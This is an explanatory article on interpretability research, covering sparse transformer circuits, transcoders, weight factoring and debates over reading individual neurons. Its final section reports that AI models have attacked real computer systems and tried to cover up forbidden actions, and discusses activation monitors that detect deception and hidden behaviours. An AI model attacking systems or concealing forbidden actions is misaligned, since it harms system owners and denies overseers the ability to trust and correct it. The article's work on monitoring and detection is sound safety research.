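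The sparse model's task subnetworks had about one sixteenth as many connections as those of a dense model with the same overall loss. Freezing only the neurons and channels in a subnetwork made performance on its task collapse, so the subnetworks are necessary for their tasks as well as nearly sufficient.

### How one model closes a quotation mark

In the quotation task, the code contains either `("` or `('`, and the model has to close the string with the matching `")` or `')`. The subnetwork for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where one of these reads from or writes to the model's running list of numbers. An edge is a nonzero weight.

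Two neurons in the first MLP layer process the opening token. One detects quotation marks by producing a positive number for either kind. The other distinguishes the two kinds by producing a positive number for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.

From the last position in the code, a later attention head uses the detector's number to attend to the opening mark and copies the type number from there. A positive type number raises the score for `")`, and a negative one raises the score for `')`.

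This account simplifies by treating the query, the signal that the last position sends out, as a constant. When the researchers fixed the query at a constant value over all the training data, the loss rose by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero. A constant therefore captures most, but not all, of what the query contributes.

The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this subnetwork have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the model uses 9 of them for this task. Some of the nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code. The explanation therefore covers how the model closes strings in this task, but not everything these components do.

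A second subnetwork determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head tests whether the average exceeds a threshold. The decompiled bracket program also used averages instead of counts.

Gao and colleagues used this explanation to predict two mistakes. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the model close a simple list twice, and a very long nested list should dilute the average until the model closes it only once. The model made both mistakes, and dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists. Correct predictions about unusual inputs are better evidence for an explanation than a good score on the inputs used to develop it.

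Gao and colleagues chose three subnetworks to study by hand because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Even so, the main channels for counting brackets have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the components the explanation leaves out have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could have traced the bracket-counting subnetwork without knowing the task in advance.

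### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. Making a model sparser at a fixed size also makes it less capable. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Sparse models are inefficient partly because of hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second in units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and about 60 trillion in its other units. A sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered, so the blocks are mostly zeros. The other units can skip the zeros but are about 16 times slower. A format that puts at least two zeros in every group of four weights can at most double the speed. A chip designed for sparse models would help, but it would need extra wiring to deliver each weight separately, so it could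 not fit as much arithmetic circuitry into the same space.

Training adds further overhead because the current method decides which weights to keep by calculating an update for every possible weight and then discarding nearly all of them. The paper's appendix treats several of these engineering problems as solvable but concludes that models of this kind can't match the efficiency of dense ones.

In cryptography, two programs that differ in size by a factor of 1,000 still count as comparable, as long as the factor grows at most polynomially with the size of the model. But that factor makes the method too expensive for a company that pays for the computation. Gao and colleagues accept that training the most capable models this way will not be feasible. They propose building a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, and hope that the mechanisms they find there also occur in larger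 dense models.

### Bridges to an existing model

A sparse model trained separately computes a different function from any dense model, even if the two have the same loss. To connect them, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations before every attention and MLP layer. The training loss penalizes differences between the translated activations and the actual ones. It also penalizes differences between the dense model's output and that of hybrids, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other. Training uses only hybrids that cross once, because L places to cross would allow 2^L possible mixtures of layers.

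The researchers tested the bridges on a dense model with four layers. They gave it code containing a double-quoted string, changed the quote-type channel in the sparse model to its value for a single-quoted string, and carried the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In another test, they changed a channel that distinguishes `while True`, which needs a colon, from `return True`, which needs a new line. The dense model's probability of a colon also rose, but less steeply.

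These results, which the paper calls preliminary, link two readable channels to directions inside a dense model. They don't show that the sparse model is even approximately equivalent to the dense one.

### One weight at a time

The 20 tasks cover only part of what a sparse model does. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers and asked whether a short description could capture when each one matters. They used one of Gao and colleagues' models, two models trained on simple stories (one sparse, one dense), and Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text.

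The method sets one weight to zero and finds the tokens whose predictions change most. A language model then writes up to 100 short Python functions to identify such tokens. For example, one weight in the sparse story model mattered mostly near words such as "called", "shouted" and "voice".

To test a function, the researchers switch the weight off everywhere except where the function returns "true". The function passes if this recovers at least 75% of the weight's effect on the loss, and if keeping the weight on only everywhere else recovers at most 25%. The function may not return "true" on more than half of the text, because otherwise a function that always returns "true" would pass.

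| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The advantage of the sparse models is clear, and it grows as the test gets stricter. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed the strictest test. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which is more than that test supports.)

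However, about 85% of the sampled weights in the best model failed the test. Some of those weights hardly affect the predictions, so their descriptions may not matter much for a rough account of the model, though an exact account would have to include them. Even a description that passes identifies only where a weight matters, not what it contributes there.

### Substitutes for the parts of a dense model

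Most attempts to read dense models work on their activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained on the activations of one layer. It converts the layer's numbers into a much longer list, often with millions of entries, and then uses that list to reconstruct the original numbers. Each entry is a candidate feature, and nearly all entries are zero on any one input. If a layer produces 3.0 and 4.1, and the autoencoder rebuilds them as 3.0 and 4.0, the missing 0.1 is the reconstruction error.

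A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain, but not how the layer computed them. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using sparse features in between, so it can replace the layer. A replacement model is a copy of the original model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers. Researchers can use it to trace how features in one layer affect features in later ones.

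Astral Codex Ten describes how early enthusiasm for such feature maps had faded by 2024 and 2025. Different teams mapped the same model and got different features. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no obvious connection. Tools built on the maps, such as lie detectors, generally did no better than simpler methods. Common summary scores often fail to show whether a feature reflects something the model learned, since even a network with random weights may preserve much of the structure already in its input.

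These methods can produce very large explanations. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work in which task subnetworks made of autoencoder features had thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges. Anthropic's 2025 replacement models produced more compact explanations of a commercial model's behaviour, but only for one prompt at a time. The connections that hold across all prompts were noisy, much like the interference weights in the one-layer model that Turner and colleagues unpacked. The method also did not fully explain what determines where attention heads attend. A collection of clear explanations for single prompts is not an equivalent program, because an equivalent program has to work for every prompt.

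### Factoring the weights

Another method rewrites the weights directly, without training a substitute network on activations. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each weight matrix W by a product AB, where A and B are both mostly zeros. Each unit between the two factors reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so it is easier to trace than a row or column of W.

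Exact factorizations of W are easy to find, but their factors are usually dense. The researchers tried two on a matrix from GPT-2 Small. Both reproduced the matrix exactly, but they were harder to read than the sparse approximation because they needed more connections to account for the same behaviour.

For a single matrix, the method reached a low error after a few thousand tokens of text, while transcoders and another trained method needed about a million. It also worked on single matrices in larger models, up to one with 27 billion parameters. Yan and colleagues inspected six of the most important units for a number-comparison task. Four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two had to do with syntax and names.

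Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small was harder, because the errors build up from layer to layer. The rewritten model had about a third as many nonzero weights in those matrices and a loss of 3.90. Keeping the same connections but training their strengths further on text reduced the loss to 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 after training on 140 times as many tokens.

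This is a large saving, but the loss measures how well the rewritten model predicts text, not how often it agrees with GPT-2. The additional training rewarded correct predictions, whether or not GPT-2 would have made them. It typically raised the probability of the correct next token by nearly 60%. Some of that change probably brought the model back towards GPT-2, but the loss doesn't measure how much.

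### What the remaining error means

None of these substitutes is an exact readable equivalent, so the obfuscation guarantee doesn't cover a substitute and its original.

Researchers could make a readable substitute match the original model exactly by adding, at each layer, the difference between the original layer's output and the substitute's. But calculating that difference for every input requires running the original layer, so the combined program would still contain everything that was unreadable in the original.

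How much the error matters depends on which inputs it affects. Yan and colleagues compared two ways of factoring a matrix. One minimizes the difference between AB and W, and the other minimizes the difference in output on typical text. When the factors had a quarter as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, the relative error in the weights was 0.366 for the version fitted to the weights and 0.415 for the version fitted to text. At this sparsity, the version fitted to text still predicted text better, because its output was more accurate on typical inputs. But fitting to text allows larger errors on unusual inputs.

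Average loss is especially uninformative about rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something unusual on one token in a million, and a substitute fails to reproduce it so badly that its loss on that token is 20 higher. The average loss rises by only 0.00002, which is less than the effect of fixing the query in the quotation example. A researcher can ignore an error of this size when studying how a model usually handles Python strings, but not when trying to rule out a rare and dangerous action.

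### Reading the neurons that are already there

Researchers don't need a readable substitute for a model if its own neurons are readable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that they can study networks directly instead of first untangling them. He thinks a well-known neuron in an early image model detects a V shape, which would explain why it responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. That mix had looked like evidence that the network packed unrelated things together. He also found a neuron in a language model that responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself", and suggests that neurons often develop responses to related things in this way.

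Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, as quoted by Mowshowitz, found that roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation). Another 7% had two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, he could interpret only 1.7% of neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

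Labelling neurons leaves the network unchanged, so it introduces no reconstruction error, but the labels themselves are approximate. Saying that a neuron "has one main job" doesn't specify how strongly it fires on each input, or what happens when thousands of neurons combine. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks its definition of a single meaning is too loose, and worries that a neuron for pointed objects could have a quite different role when it fires together with another neuron.

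Reading a model this way would be easier if only a few neurons mattered at any moment. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's technical companion. They tested one Qwen model that uses only selected parts of each layer for each token, and those parts contain 4,096 neurons. When they kept only the 320 most active of these neurons (about 7.8%) in each layer, the loss rose by 2.9%.

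inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by a pseudonymous author, applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs on each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number it needs is about 20 times higher. A reader who wants to follow every step of one prediction therefore has more to read in a larger model, even if each neuron is easier to label.

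### Whether to aim for a complete explanation

Cammarata expects understanding to compound, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can be doing. He calls it "highly speculative" that this might be most of what interpretability needs. Gao and colleagues are also hopeful about larger readable models, especially if AI systems help interpret them, but they accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

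In 2025 Nanda argued that interpretability is unlikely to provide highly reliable safeguards for AI far more capable than people. He meant safeguards with something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and had previously believed that interpretability could provide them. His reasons included that the best tools leave errors nobody knows how to remove, and that researchers who find no sign of deception in a model may have missed it. He did not think testing a model's behaviour would be reliable enough either, and recommended combining several imperfect methods. He was less sure how his forecast would hold up once AI systems do much of the research.

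Someone who understood 99.9% of a model could try running only that part, replacing the original with a readable approximation. The approximation's mistakes would matter less than its safety. This would be a good reason to build one even if no exact readable equivalent exists. But the features in current substitutes take precise numerical values, which may carry information that the labels leave out. Many parts that each make sense could also behave unexpectedly when combined.

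Anthropic's interpretability team has already shifted from seeking complete explanations to doing work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Another is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people may catch fewer problems by reading their output. This makes it more urgent to improve and use monitors that inspect a model's activations.

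A monitor of this kind has to answer a narrow question, such as whether a model is planning to deceive its user, so it doesn't need a program that reproduces everything the model does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons for several such purposes. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. Neurons also helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appear to hide it instead of removing it.
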